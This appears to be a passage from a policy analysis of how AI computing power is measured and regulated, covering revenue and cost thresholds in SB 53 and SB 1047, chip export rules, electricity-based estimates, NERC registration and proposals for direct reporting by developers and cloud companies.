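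Reported revenue is easier to change through accounting choices. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million of gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Suppose a developer sells $200 million of services directly, and customers spend another $500 million on its models through a cloud company. If it books the full $500 million, as Anthropic does, its revenue is $700 million and the heavier duties apply. If it books only a 20% share, as OpenAI did, its revenue is $300 million and they don't. A regulator could insist that "gross" means the larger sum, but the company's published accounts would show the smaller one. Anthropic and OpenAI are both far above the threshold, so the choice matters only for smaller developers.

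A revenue threshold can also exclude a company that trains large models with investors' money and has little revenue yet, while a small laboratory inside Alphabet passes easily because of the group's advertising sales.

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, used training cost as well as operations to define the models it covered. Developers that owned their chips and those that rented them would both have priced computing at the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as they reasonably assessed it. Without that rule, they could have reported different costs for the same work. In the running example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations causes about $26 million of server depreciation. An owner could have reported that amount, while a renter would have reported a higher cost.

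It was unclear which market price the $100 million cost test should use. At its contract rate, the example training run costs about $46 million, which is below the threshold. At posted prices, which are roughly six times as high, it costs about $280 million. Calculating a true average would also require private negotiated prices. Epoch AI estimates that hourly GPU prices rose about 30% during the first months of 2026, which would have pushed some training runs above the threshold without any increase in computing. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a similar cost test, but the final law uses revenue.

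The export rule measures the capacity a data centre provides by adding up the total processing performance (TPP) of its chips. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Twelve million units of TPP therefore correspond to about 760 H100s. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster would be about 120 times over the limit.

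This threshold depends on use, so calling the contract a lease or a service makes no difference. In guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) tied licences to the headquarters of the company that the chips were for, which allowed a Malaysian company to buy them and rent them out. In November, BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Splitting the work between sites might still avoid the threshold, because it applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. Two sites with 700 H100s each could stay under it if they didn't share work or data as a unified whole.

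The rule now also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes an exemption for companies with headquarters in the United States, subject to monthly reports. In these countries, the rule therefore still depends on who owns a data centre as well as who uses it.

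### Capex in policy debates

None of these rules mentions capex, so the objection that its flaws hardly matter for regulation holds for deciding who must comply. A lawyer deciding whether a model falls under SB 53, for example, does not need a cash flow statement.

Officials rely more on capex and similar sums when they decide where a problem lies and how urgent it is. Federal Reserve staff use hyperscalers' capex as a main indicator of demand for AI infrastructure. In February 2025 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France and compared it with the American Stargate programme. Much of the money was to come from investors in the United Arab Emirates and Canada, and the data centres it was to pay for could serve customers anywhere. Macron was therefore comparing the financing and location of data centres, which did not show how much computing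 power French developers would have.

Epoch AI lists policymakers among the intended readers of its ownership figures, which rest partly on hyperscalers' capex. An official who cites the finding that Chinese companies own 5% of AI computing power may therefore be relying on company accounts without knowing it. Epoch AI's text includes a caveat about rented capacity, but it is easy to leave out when copying the number into a briefing.

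Accounting conventions are unlikely to decide whether a particular company must comply with a law, but they can affect which companies and countries lawmakers worry about. The Chinese rentals are the clearest example, because American controls had focused on sales for years.

### Chip counts, electricity and direct reporting

Chip counts avoid the distinction between capex and opex, but they still have some timing problems. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not be used until months later. Converting chips to H100 equivalents ignores differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers the result most accurate for training. Because chip counts are based on sales, a second estimate is required to work out who uses the chips, and for Google and Meta this involves a good deal of guesswork.

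Electricity use is harder to reclassify than spending, which makes it a useful second way to estimate computing power. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From the 2025 figure and the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.6 million. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives about 506,000 and the electricity method 384,000. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew 3.2-fold over 2025 by the spending method and 4.5-fold by the electricity method.

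Electricity figures can be misread too. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building losses, which Epoch AI thinks unlikely, its computing power would be a little over one million H100 equivalents. A figure rounded to 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so growth in 2024 could have been anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold. Computing power per megawatt also varies by chip. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt of Amazon's Trainium2 chips provides about 750 H100 equivalents, compared with about 980 for a mix of Nvidia and Google chips.

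Better data on individual computing sites may come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid and is preparing rules for very large sites. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) explains that an August draft would register the owner and the operator of such a site separately. The reliability standards themselves passed a final ballot in October and went to NERC's board, according to Patel's *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026). In the running example, the register would probably name the property company, the cloud company, or both. It would be a good record of where the electricity goes, but it would not have to include the developer.

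Only the companies know who uses which computing power, which is the main argument for direct reporting. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments set up confidential reporting on how developers divide their computing between uses, perhaps with only industry totals published. It also recommends reporting on how developers' research spending splits between capital and labour. Measuring that split would require a common rule for rented chips, since a developer that rents its computing could otherwise appear to use much less capital than one that owns it.

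The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption, and to give this information to regulators on request. The requirement covers individual models, not a developer's total computing power. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires applicants for certain chip export licences to list remote users that are based, or have parent companies, in China and several other countries. Such a list for Aolani's cluster would have included ByteDance.

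Reports from developers and from cloud companies would have different weaknesses. A developer can total what it rents from all its suppliers, which no single supplier can do, but it has reasons to misstate that total when investors or regulators will see it. A cloud company knows how many chip-hours it sold and has less reason to misstate them, but it may not know who ultimately uses them if they are resold. Microsoft, for instance, rents computing power from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. Regulators would do better to match the two sets of reports than to add them, because a contract that appears in only one set is either an error or something they would want to ask about.
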